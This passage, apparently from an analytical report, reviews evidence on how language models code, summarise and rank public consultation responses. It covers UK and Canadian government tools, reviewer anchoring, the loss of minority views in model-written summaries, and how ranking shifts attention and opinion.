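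Editing by officials may have caused part of the problem. When the Scottish reviewers rechecked the responses they had marked "Other", they found that Consult's original long list had covered most of the missing themes. They concluded that they should have changed the list less. In the Work and Pensions test, reviewers marked only 4.5% of responses as fitting no listed theme. The rate was almost the same for people with and without a disability.

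A human check of the list can also miss rare points. The Department for Transport gives users a calculator for how many responses to read. With 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each raised by at least 5% of people, it recommends a random sample of 120, which is enough to find themes of that size. But a point raised by 1% of people, or 50 responses, has about a 30% chance of not appearing in the sample. The department's tool therefore also looks for rare themes that could matter for policy, called "golden insights", and officials review those too.

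The department's tool reports a margin of uncertainty for each theme's share of responses, but the margin covers only the variation expected from a different sample. It doesn't cover errors in assigning responses to themes, or the different shares that another theme list would produce. The developers had hoped to use the models' confidence to identify doubtful assignments, but it was close to the maximum for every assignment, including those that reviewers judged wrong.

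### When reviewers see the tool's answer first

Reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and could change the ticks. In the Work and Pensions test, they spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. Ticking themes in advance creates a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer might accept a reasonable set of themes even if they would have chosen a different one on their own.

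The Department for Transport evaluated its own tool with a blind test, in which people coded the responses without seeing the tool's answers, and a live test, in which they corrected the tool's output.

| | Blind test | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on assignments, corrected for chance (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.91 |

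Anchoring probably explains only part of the gap, because the two tests used different questions and mostly different people. Crowdworkers helped code eight of the 11 blind questions, while policy officials and researchers did the live reviews. On the three blind questions that the department's own researchers coded, the average F1 was 0.82. The tool found 75% of the themes for those three questions, compared with 84% in the live review of 19 questions from the same public call for ideas. These closer comparisons suggest an anchoring effect of around ten points, although other differences between the tests could explain some of that.

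In the Water Commission's figures, nearly all the agreement between the two groups of reviewers consisted of both accepting Consult's answer. One group left that answer unchanged for 64% of the responses and the other for 69%, and at least one group did so for 83%, so both did so for about 50%. The two groups gave the same answer for 55%. When both changed Consult's answer, they made the same change less than a third of the time. Consult may have been right about the easy responses while the others were hard, or its suggestions may have made the two groups more likely to agree.

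The US study has a small example of the same influence. A human annotator labelled 40 comments alone, then saw the four models' labels and could revise. The annotator changed 21 labels, 12 of them to an idea that a model had suggested. For a comment about families who couldn't afford or reach healthy food, the annotator changed "Proposal improves health of less-affluent people" to "Proposal improves population health outcomes", which no longer mentions the people the commenter was worried about. Anyone asked to reconsider will change some answers, so the models' labels can't account for all of the changes.

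There is also evidence that reviewers overrule the tool. In the Work and Pensions consultation, Consult also sorted responses from a campaign website. In the first round, two reviewers checked each response. They could see Consult's answers, but its F1 scores against them were only about 0.46 and 0.42. The reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86.

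The Incubator for AI treats that jump as encouraging but doesn't explain it. The jump matters because the headline comparison uses the same two rounds. The score of 0.71 between reviewers comes from the first round, and Consult's 0.82 comes from the second. Between the rounds, policy experts gave further feedback on the themes, which may have made the themes easier to apply. So these figures don't establish that Consult agrees with reviewers more than reviewers agree with each other.

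The Department for Transport's blind test gives better evidence on that point. On the eight questions where crowdworkers did the coding, the tool agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another, by 0.02 to 0.05 on the kappa scale. On the one blind question where two of the department's researchers coded the same 50 responses, the researchers agreed with each other more (0.77) than the tool agreed with people (0.60). The tool seems about as consistent as a crowdworker and perhaps less consistent than a trained researcher who helped write the theme list.

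None of these evaluations ran the simple test that would measure anchoring directly. In that test, reviewers would all get the same responses and the same list, but a randomly chosen half would see the tool's ticks and the other half would see a blank form.

### Whether the findings conflict

The US and UK results mostly measure different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 1.4% figure is for models that invent their own labels, while Consult's scores are for one tool applying a list that officials have already approved. The most comparable figures are the US theme accuracies with the 17 categories, from 41% to 70%, and the 60% to 73% of UK responses that reviewers left unchanged. Gemini and GPT-5.4, the two best models in the US study, fall within or very near the UK range. This comparison is rough because the UK tools had to get several themes right and their reviewers could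 see the tools' answers.

The UK evaluations don't contradict the finding that performance varies between models, because each tested a single tool and can't show what would happen if the government replaced the model inside it. The Department for Transport found that it had to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests whenever it changed models. A good score for Consult with GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence about Consult with another model. A newer model may well do better, since the two older or smaller models did worst in the US study.

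The final table also changes less than disagreement about single comments suggests, because some errors cancel out. If a model wrongly moves 20 comments from cost to safety and another 20 from safety to cost, the totals stay the same. In the Department for Transport's blind test, F1 was 0.75, but the model's ranking of themes by size had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from people's coding. The correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.98 across questions, and was lowest where many themes were almost the same size. Najera and colleagues don't report whether the four models ranked the 17 categories differently.

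The UK claim of near-identical rankings holds only for a given list of themes. If another model had proposed the themes, the table might have had different rows. The Department for Transport describes a 2024 experiment, run by several of the people who later built its tool, in which models made their own list of themes and then assigned the responses to it. The best model's F1 was only 0.45 against people who had also made their own list, because any theme missing from the model's list also counted as an error in every response that raised it. That score is far below those for a shared list, and is the best available estimate of how well models match people when nobody fixes the themes first.

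Human analysts might differ from one another as much as models do. The department looked for studies comparing theme lists that separate human teams had built from the same responses, and found none. Without one, nobody can tell whether switching models changes a theme list more than switching analysts would. A department can still reduce the risk by having two models propose lists and asking officials to look at the themes that appear in only one. Najera and colleagues similarly recommend keeping each model's labels and sending the comments on which the models disagree to a human reader.

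### New Zealand's trial and Consult's rollout

Unlike the UK evaluations, a trial in New Zealand used three language models. Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how researchers worked with the ministries responsible for business, education and primary industries, using the models to summarise and analyse submissions to public consultations. The university published the findings in a report, *Using LLMs in Public Consultation Submissions*.

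There is considerable pressure to use such tools in New Zealand. RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* discusses 300,000 submissions to Parliament, more than any member could read. Eddie Clark, a public-law lecturer who criticises this use of AI, pointed out that officials had processed large numbers of submissions before AI was widely available.

In the UK, Consult is still in its pilot phase but already in regular use. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, it has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Demand exceeds capacity, and the government's July notice, *Consult* (2026), invites teams to join a waiting list.

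## What disappears when models summarise public input

A language model that drafts the summary of a consultation has to choose again what to include. A table of themes at least shows how many comments fall under each one, but a prose summary can omit those counts.

### How a summary selects

Suppose the city's summary of the comments on late buses has one sentence about the people who ride them: "Respondents raised concerns about late-evening access and asked the city to consider alternatives." The comments behind it include these four:

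- "Without the bus I walk home alone for an hour."
- "A taxi home costs more than I earn in an hour."
- "Drop this plan."
- "You have already decided, and this consultation is for show."

The sentence merges the first two comments, turning both danger and cost into "access". It softens the third from a demand to a request and leaves out the fourth. It also doesn't show whether "respondents" means three people or 700. Yet a check for invented claims would find nothing wrong, because every part of the sentence traces back to something a participant wrote.

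Every summary leaves things out. If ten sentences cover 1,000 comments, the proportional share for a view held by ten people is about a tenth of a sentence. Omission becomes a problem when some kinds of views disappear more than their numbers justify. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research in which summarising systems could suppress minority viewpoints even though the summaries were similar in meaning.

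Personal experience may be especially likely to disappear from summaries. *DOCKET* (2026) had models write comments on proposed US regulations and compared them with real ones. About 60% of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. Writing a comment is a different task from summarising one, but a model with the same tendencies would tend to reduce a nurse's account of walking home to a general point about "access".

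### Eighteen models summarise 3,000 opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models as summarisers with a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers asked people in the United States ten questions on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance. Three hundred people answered each question, giving 3,000 opinions, and five models wrote 750 summaries of groups of these. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that view (representativeness), how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

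Having people rate every summary by every model would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small language model on 3,600 of these judgements to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. Its predictions correlated only modestly with people's actual ratings, at about 0.48, but the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only about 0.20.

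The trained judge scored the 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Their averages ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini, or roughly 3.4 and 4.0 on the raters' five-point scale. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 all scored within 0.01 of GPT-5-mini.

An agency that switched between these leading models would therefore hardly change the average score, but it might change who feels represented. Two summaries with the same average can please different people, and the study doesn't report whether the models missed the same opinions. The exact order of the 18 models is also uncertain. For the five models that people had rated, the judge's ranking on representativeness correlated at 0.60 with people's ranking, and a random ranking of five models would match people's ranking at least that well about one time in six.

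Scores rose as the models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100. The researchers conclude that models fail to use larger sets. But the first 100 opinions may already contain most of the common views, which would leave little to gain from adding more.

In a test reported in the paper's appendix, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and the order of the opinions made no clear difference to how they fared. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists order bias among its findings. The test covered only two models, but the result suggests that input order matters less for summaries than for rankings.

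### Whose opinions the summaries missed

The same researchers tested whether summaries cover minority opinions less well, using two definitions of a minority. For the first, they collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model's summary represented those who said yes less well than the rest. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, or about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and about 0.02 on AI.

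For the second definition, software selected the 10% of opinions least like the others on the same side or topic. Across all ten questions, these scored 0.036 lower on average, or about 0.3 of a point. Randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 lower, so group size doesn't explain the gap. The gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 depending on the model, so switching models would do very little to reduce it, though switching can considerably change a ranking or a list of themes.

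The two definitions identified groups that overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who felt they were in the minority held common views but expressed them hesitantly. One, for example, wanted more data before judging the tariffs. The people selected by the software included one who thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, and another who uses AI to help brew kombucha. A report to a minister could omit the comment about kombucha, but the argument about race is harder to dismiss because officials may not have thought of it.

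These gaps also depend on the judge model, which may miss an unusual opinion that is in the summary. But a judge that predicts ratings imperfectly tends to give scores close to the average, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The 4,500 human ratings could help settle this, since each rater also wrote an opinion, but the minority analysis uses only the judge model.

### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

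In October 2025, Canada's innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public 26 questions about the country's next AI strategy. The questions covered eight subjects, from research talent to security. More than 11,300 people and organisations gave over 64,600 responses. The results came out on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026).

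ISED's official report, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), describes how the ministry used AI. Survey software analysed keywords, topics and sentiment. Four language models (Cohere Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) read the submissions and sorted them into themes and subthemes. People reviewed the work at several stages and made sure that at least 90% of the sorting was successful. The ministry also used the models' output in the report's text, "paraphrased or taken directly". ISED called the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

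The 90% figure applies to the sorting, and the report describes no test of whether its prose reflects the responses. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Blair Attard-Frost also objected that ISED had not disclosed its prompts, thresholds and review procedures, or which passages a model wrote.

The report is very compressed. Its section on safe AI and public trust covers three questions in six sentences (about 90 words) and gives no numbers. The report states that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for top AI talent, but nobody can tell how many did, as BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out.

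The same news site, BetaKit, later counted keywords in the raw responses. Its article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms came up in 27% and productivity in 21%. These counts are rough, since a person who writes "investment" may be for or against it, and several questions used such words themselves. The report lists its themes in the order of the questionnaire's eight subjects, so placing AI adoption second does not support BetaKit's suggestion that the report overstates the importance of productivity.

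The report's conclusion is softer in places than its main text. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa noticed that the main text contains calls for "strict regulation" and penalties, while the conclusion refers to "regulatory clarity" and a "general consensus" on transparency, audits and AI literacy. She overlooked the conclusion's call for strict liability laws. But the main text's "strong skepticism" towards generative AI is missing from the conclusion, so an official who read only the last pages would not learn of it.

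The strategy followed on 4 June 2026. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, called it high-level and light on timelines and details, so it is hard to tell from the strategy how much the summary influenced it.

### Geist's comparison of the expert reports

ISED had also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports, and it used the same AI-assisted method to summarise the reports. The law professor Michael Geist uploaded all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. He concluded in *An Illusion of Consensus* that ISED's account consistently softened the experts' advice.

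| Subject | The expert reports, according to Geist | ISED's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Canada is good at research but fails to turn it into products and large companies | Eight subjects side by side, each with its own recommendations |
| Speed | Slow procurement, funding and approvals are holding the country back | Calls to streamline procurement and funding, with no warning that Canada may already be falling behind |
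| Public money | Some experts think grants shield firms from competition and that the government should buy their products instead | Support for grants in one passage and for government purchasing in another |
| Regulation | Some want rules quickly, while others fear that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms | "Widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined rules |

The official summary therefore covers most of the experts' topics. Its main omission is the disagreement among the experts. A minister could read that experts favour both grants and government purchasing without learning that some want one to replace the other.

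Geist's comparison doesn't show that ISED's models caused this. He asked for disagreements, while ISED's stated aim was to "identify common themes", and the same model would probably write quite different summaries for those two requests. His own summaries could also contain mistakes. But Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser quoted by BetaKit, read some of the reports himself and came to a similar view. He found the experts' diagnosis "often remarkably consistent", but not their prescriptions.

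The softening affected both sides of the debate. Geist's examples include experts who wanted the government to move faster and regulate cautiously, while Scassa's include members of the public who wanted strict rules.

### How Mahajan's audit measures coverage

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, measured how closely ISED's summary matched what people had written. The audit covers two of the eight subjects: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. Removing French responses, very short ones, near-duplicates and off-topic text left 5,253 responses from 2,861 people, most of whom had answered on both subjects.

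An embedding model turned every response into a list of 3,072 numbers, and did the same for each of the six sentences in the official summary of that subject. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. Each response's coverage is its similarity to the closest sentence:

coverage = the highest of cos(response, sentence 1), …, cos(response, sentence 6)

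A response's coverage is the highest of its sentence similarities, so a response with similarities of 0.20, 0.35, 0.58, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.40 has a coverage of 0.58. Mahajan counts a response as excluded if its coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average for its subject.

For comparison, Mahajan replaced the six official sentences with six randomly drawn responses, recalculated everyone's coverage, and repeated this 2,000 times.

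| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| Average coverage by the official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage by six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Shortfall of the official summary | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Excluded responses | 16.9% | 15.3% |

Software also grouped the responses by similarity into nine clusters for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o-mini named each cluster based on ten typical responses. Exclusion varied widely between clusters.

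| Cluster | Subject | Responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5% |
| Rejection of AI | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
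| Building trust through education and regulation | Trust | 584 | 1.7% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that AI summaries can manufacture a consensus by filtering out dissent, and attributes this to how language models summarise.

### Testing the audit

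The overall exclusion rates are a very poor measure of the summary's quality. In any set of scores that roughly follows a bell curve, about 16% fall below a cut-off set one standard deviation under the average. If ISED had written a much better summary that raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the cut-off would also have risen by 0.2, and the same people would still count as excluded.

The comparison with random responses is more informative, but it isn't fair. Each random "sentence" is a whole response of up to three answers joined together, while each sentence in the official summary makes one or two points. Whole responses to the same three questions will naturally resemble each other. Participants also write alike, in the first person and in everyday language, while the summary is written in the style of a government report. Mahajan's methods include a style-adjusted version of the official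 summary, which could have shown how much style matters, but the article gives no result for it.

The shortfall is also less certain than it looks. Mahajan reports that the official summaries' low coverage would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 draws. But based on the published averages, their coverage is only about two standard deviations below that of a typical draw, which would normally happen in about one draw in 50. A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares all the responses with all the summary sentences. By this measure, the trust summary was only 0.8 standard deviations worse than a typical random draw, and roughly one draw in five would be at least that bad.

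At least one other published figure must be wrong. The audit reports Gini coefficients for coverage (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of 0.183 in education and 0.148 in trust, but given the published averages and cut-offs, they cannot exceed about 0.15 and 0.13.

Mahajan also compared key phrases. About 77% of the phrases in the education summary appeared in participants' responses, but only 13% of participants' phrases appeared in the summary. Mahajan regards this imbalance as inconsistent with good-faith compression, but any short text drawn from a long one will show it. The software had extracted 30 phrases from the summary and 2,272 from the responses. Even a summary made entirely of quotations from the responses would contain only a small share of participants' phrases.

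Some sceptical clusters were covered almost completely, so inclusion didn't split neatly between supporters and critics. The summary covered almost everyone in the cluster labelled as sceptical of AI in education. In the trust data, the published rates leave only about ten excluded responses for the two clusters not in the table, so the summary must also have covered nearly all of the 415 responses labelled "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness".

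By contrast, half of the cluster that wanted transparency and regulation counts as excluded, even though the official summary opens with the statement that trust depends on transparency and accountability. Either GPT-4o-mini's label for the cluster is misleading or low coverage doesn't mean that a view is missing. Mahajan accepts that the measure can't fully separate missing views from views that the summary covers in more general terms. For example, "AI will destroy the teaching profession" is some distance from "concerns about job displacement", even though the second is a fair generalisation of the first. Mahajan treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a view was excluded.

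The measure can also overstate coverage. Embeddings tend to capture what a text is about better than which side it takes, so "teach AI in every school" and "keep AI out of every school" may get similar scores. The cluster sceptical of AI in education had almost the same average coverage (0.576) as the cluster in favour of integrating AI into schools (0.573). Some of the sceptics may count as covered only because the summary discusses the same subject.

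### What survives these objections

Responses critical of AI still fall below the cut-off more often when all the clusters are counted. Each subject has three clusters whose labels suggest scepticism, criticism or rejection of AI. In education, about 34% of the responses in those clusters fall below the cut-off, compared with 8% of all others. For trust, the figures are about 30% and 8%. These ratios of about four to one are far smaller than Mahajan's "up to 90 times", which compares the most extreme clusters, but they are still large. The cut-off is adjustable, but that doesn't undermine the comparison, because the same cut-off applies to both groups.

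The choice of embedding model doesn't explain the pattern either. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other models, and the same clusters did badly. Each new model agreed with the original on 86% to 91% of the decisions about who was excluded, compared with about 73% expected from two random selections.

Response length explains little of the difference in coverage. Short responses had about 0.04 less coverage than longer ones, other things being equal, while the most distrustful cluster was 0.22 below the average. Assertive wording raised coverage by about 0.02, and cautious wording also raised it slightly, so the penalty for hedging that judge models apply to scientific papers doesn't appear here.

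People with low coverage on one subject also tended to have low coverage on the other. Of the 2,392 who answered on both, 154 counted as excluded each time, compared with about 54 if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan suggests that this is partly because of how they write, and warns that AI summaries could leave out some citizens' views whatever the subject. A simpler explanation is that people who distrust AI say so each time a ministry asks them about it.

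The most convincing evidence does not depend on embeddings. According to Mahajan, responses in the education cluster with the lowest coverage expressed concern about data exploitation, corporate control of educational technology and the loss of traditional teaching. The six official sentences on education mention none of these concerns and instead list job displacement, environmental harm and cognitive dependency. Similarly, some respondents doubted that anyone could hold technology companies to account. If the trust summary includes them at all, it groups them with those asking for audits and oversight bodies.

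ISED's account of the online consultation also never states that some people wanted no AI at all, although the clusters labelled as opposing or rejecting AI contain 16% of the education responses and 12% of the trust responses. The account mentions scepticism several times and describes people as "divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks", but it presents critics as people who want AI introduced carefully. That is an easier position than outright opposition for a government planning to promote AI.

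Some of those responses may have been too vague or off-topic to warrant inclusion in a six-sentence summary. The raw data are public, so a researcher could check by reading all 193 responses in the most excluded cluster.

The audit doesn't show whether the models or the people at ISED removed these views. The models sorted the responses and drafted text, reviewers corrected it, and someone chose what to paraphrase. Scassa points out that people put a spin on things without AI too. The DeliberationBank results show that models working alone cover unusual opinions somewhat less well, so the models could have contributed to the loss. But neither study scored human-written summaries of the same comments. To separate the two causes, researchers could give the same responses to several models and several experienced civil servants, ask each for six sentences, and have people who hold the minority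 views judge the results without knowing who wrote them.

### Summaries that readers can check

Checking a summary takes more work than checking a theme label, because a reviewer has to know what is missing. In *Disentangling Threads* (2026), researchers who used AI to analyse online forums could check tags against the comments fairly quickly, but summaries took more effort, and the researchers ended up reading the full comments anyway. With 64,600 responses, reviewers can read only a sample in full.

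One remedy is to link each sentence of a summary to the comments behind it. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a civic project in which models combined several residents' contributions into first-person stories. The 124 stories cited the original input, and people evaluated the stories closely before publication. Citations let a reader check whether a sentence softens what people wrote, but they don't show which comments were never cited. Software could list those separately.

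Including numbers in summaries would also help. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* describes a method that makes a model work out how common each opinion is before it writes. This can improve coverage of minority views with larger models but works less reliably with small ones. If the summary includes those figures, a minister can also see whether "many" means 60% or 6%, as long as the counts are right.

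A more cautious approach is to let AI write less. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes between using AI to find consensus among positions people have written and using it to generate consensus statements, which risks replacing the deliberation it is meant to support. A summary could instead quote a comment verbatim from each large group, including the angriest group.

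Mahajan has released an open-source tool that shows officials which responses a draft summary covers poorly, so they can revise it before publication. Participants can also use it to check whether a summary reflects their own submission. Officials who reread the comments it flags could catch omissions like the ones in the education summary. But if the coverage score became a target, a ministry could easily raise it by borrowing the critics' vocabulary without reporting what they wanted.

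## Whether a changed ranking changes opinions and decisions

A new ranking affects the result of a consultation only if people read different arguments because of it and then act differently. They can do this without changing their minds. For example, on a platform that shortlists proposals by likes, a proposal that more people see will usually collect more likes.

### From position to attention

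In March 2012, the UK government's petition site began listing on its homepage the six petitions with the most signatures in the previous hour. In *How digital design shapes political participation*, Hale, John and colleagues (2018) used hourly signature counts for 19,789 petitions from before and after the change. The list did not raise the total number of signatures per day, but the most popular petitions gained signatures at the expense of less popular ones. Petitions in different places on the list also fared differently.

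The list showed visitors that a petition was popular and also made it easy to find, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. A model's ranking that hides vote counts would only affect how easy items are to find.

Ballot studies come closer to isolating the effect of position. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) studied more than 29,000 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021, in which officials had randomized the order of names. Candidates gained votes when they were listed first, and non-white candidates gained significantly more than white ones. Estimates from other elections range from about half a percentage point to three points, with some of the largest in nonpartisan races. Janssens and Van De Putte note that the effect also depends on how much voters know about the candidates.

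The effect of order may be larger than a few percentage points on a deliberation platform. A ballot is usually short enough for voters to see every name, but most visitors to a list of thousands of proposals will never reach the lower places.

However, many platforms don't give everyone the same order. In *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting*, Hausladen (2026) examined city websites that run Consul and found that all of them used random order by default. Many also let visitors sort by date, number of comments or votes. Hausladen criticises these options for favouring proposals that are already visible, but they affect only the visitors who choose them.

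Sorting by comments is easy to exploit. On Munich's site, 69% of the proposals in 2025 had no comments, so a few comments could move a proposal far up the list. In 2026, a single account wrote around 40% of the comments, mostly on its own proposals and those of one other account.

### From attention to opinion

The largest reported effects of ranking on opinion come from experiments with search engines. In Robert Epstein's early experiments, with 4,556 participants in two countries, search results that favoured one candidate shifted the preferences of undecided voters, with vote margins as high as 80% in some demographic groups after one search. The most responsive groups don't show the typical effect, and undecided voters are easier to sway than other people. Epstein and Li (2024) later tested topics other than elections in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything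 at all*. They recruited 1,137 US residents and screened out those with strong opinions on the topic, who are the people a consultation tends to attract.

Field experiments on social media have found smaller effects. Their conditions are also closer to those of a deliberation platform, because people saw the changed rankings during their normal use of a website.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had a language model score political posts on X for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes. For one group, software pushed the worst posts far down the feed for a week, which cut the number people saw by 91%. A second group saw more of these posts. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of the site.

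In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023.

| Experiment | Participants | Change to the feed | Effect |
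|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 | Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 | More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Five rankings meant to reduce division or inform | Gap in warmth between the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 | Algorithm switched on | Political views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
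| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 | Algorithm switched off | No significant effect on political views |

Participant numbers include the control groups, whose feeds stayed the same.

The first three results concern people's feelings about political opponents rather than their views on policy. Only the X experiment in 2023 found an effect on policy views. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching did not measurably change their party loyalty or their feelings towards the two parties.

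Most of these experiments changed which posts were in the feed as well as their order. X's algorithm adds posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and three of the five rankings Stray and colleagues tested added or replaced posts. The other two only reordered them. The first moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down, and reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. The second only moved constructive posts up, and its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The two results were too close to show which method works better.

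Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. They also cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, removed political advertisements or restored the chronological feed. None of these changes detectably affected political attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for some of these null results. People who switched to X's algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and users kept following such accounts after the algorithm was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect the algorithm had earlier. If deliberation platforms work similarly, organisers who replace a biased ranking halfway through a consultation may not undo its influence, because participants will already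 have read, liked and answered the arguments it favoured.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the choice of model. Stray and colleagues come closest, since they randomly assigned people to different rankings, but those rankings differed in both aim and method. A direct test would give two models the same instructions and comments to rank, show each participant one of the resulting lists, and survey everyone before and afterwards.

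### Arguments in group discussions

Rankings can influence opinion only if the arguments themselves do. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for this influence in online discussions among 617 people from 38 US colleges and universities. Participants discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 small groups, and answered the same questions before and after. GPT-4o labelled each of 6,232 statements as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2). GPT-4 rated the statements for new ideas and for justification (the researchers' term for examples and anecdotes), using the same five-point scale as the earlier Stanford test.

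Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it. If one group's average statement was neutral and another's was halfway between neutral and supportive, the second group's opinion typically rose 0.8 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. When justification was one point above average, that difference was about 1.0. New ideas made no clear difference, but this may be partly due to poor measurement, since the research assistants in that test could hardly agree on novelty.

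The study doesn't prove that the statements changed people's minds, because participants who had already started to support a proposal after reading the briefing would also speak in its favour. But people who said nothing about a proposal shifted in the same direction as their group, about three quarters as far. Random assignment to groups makes it harder to attribute this shift to what individuals had read beforehand. The silent members may still have been following the majority rather than its reasons.

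If the link is causal, a ranking that favours comments with examples would give more influence to whichever side tells more stories. For the bus plan, that would probably be the night workers.

Opinions also shift without any discussion. In a larger event about the metaverse, 6,342 people deliberated and 6,101 only answered the survey twice. Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the order of participants, from least to most supportive, before and after. On a typical question, about 38% of pairs of people switched order among those who deliberated, compared with about 35% in the survey-only group. Without a control group, researchers could easily mistake this instability for persuasion.

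### Conversations with a model

A language model can also influence opinion by talking to people directly. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 people in the United States chat with one of six models. Three quarters discussed a set of policy proposals (65 in all, across 12 topics), and the rest talked about travel. The researchers compared the results with four earlier Deliberative Polls, in which a representative sample read balanced material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts, with a survey before and after.

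After chatting for an average of ten minutes, about 44% of the people who discussed policy said the chat had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on US political issues and 1.30 on rules for chatbots, although some of that movement is normal variation in survey answers. Across the proposals, the shifts were positively associated with those in the earlier polls, but the travel group showed no such association.

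However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was practically unchanged after the chats, whereas it had narrowed by 0.31 points in the Deliberative Polls.

Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models' effects on opinion. This is only weak evidence that the models are interchangeable, because about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, too few to detect a small difference. The experiment also tested conversation rather than ranking, and two models that are equally persuasive in a chat might still put different citizens' comments at the top of a list.

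### From opinion or summary to decision

Selection affects decisions most directly where support determines which proposals get on the agenda. In Munich's 2025 participatory budget, citizens could like 459 proposals, and the 20 with the most likes went to the final vote on how to spend €1 million. Janssens and Van De Putte describe a similar rule in Madrid, where a proposal goes to a binding public poll if 1% of citizens support it. Under such rules, anything that brings a proposal more readers can help it reach a vote.

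On the UK petition site, a petition needed 10,000 signatures for an official response and 100,000 for a parliamentary debate. Only 0.7% of petitions reached the first threshold, and 0.1% reached the second. The homepage list moved signatures towards petitions that were already popular, so it could determine whether a petition close to either threshold reached it.

Even a very successful petition doesn't oblige a government to act. Hale and colleagues cite a 2007 petition against road pricing, with 1.8 million signatures, that many people regard as a key reason the government changed its policy. But a policy that unpopular was probably at risk for other reasons too.

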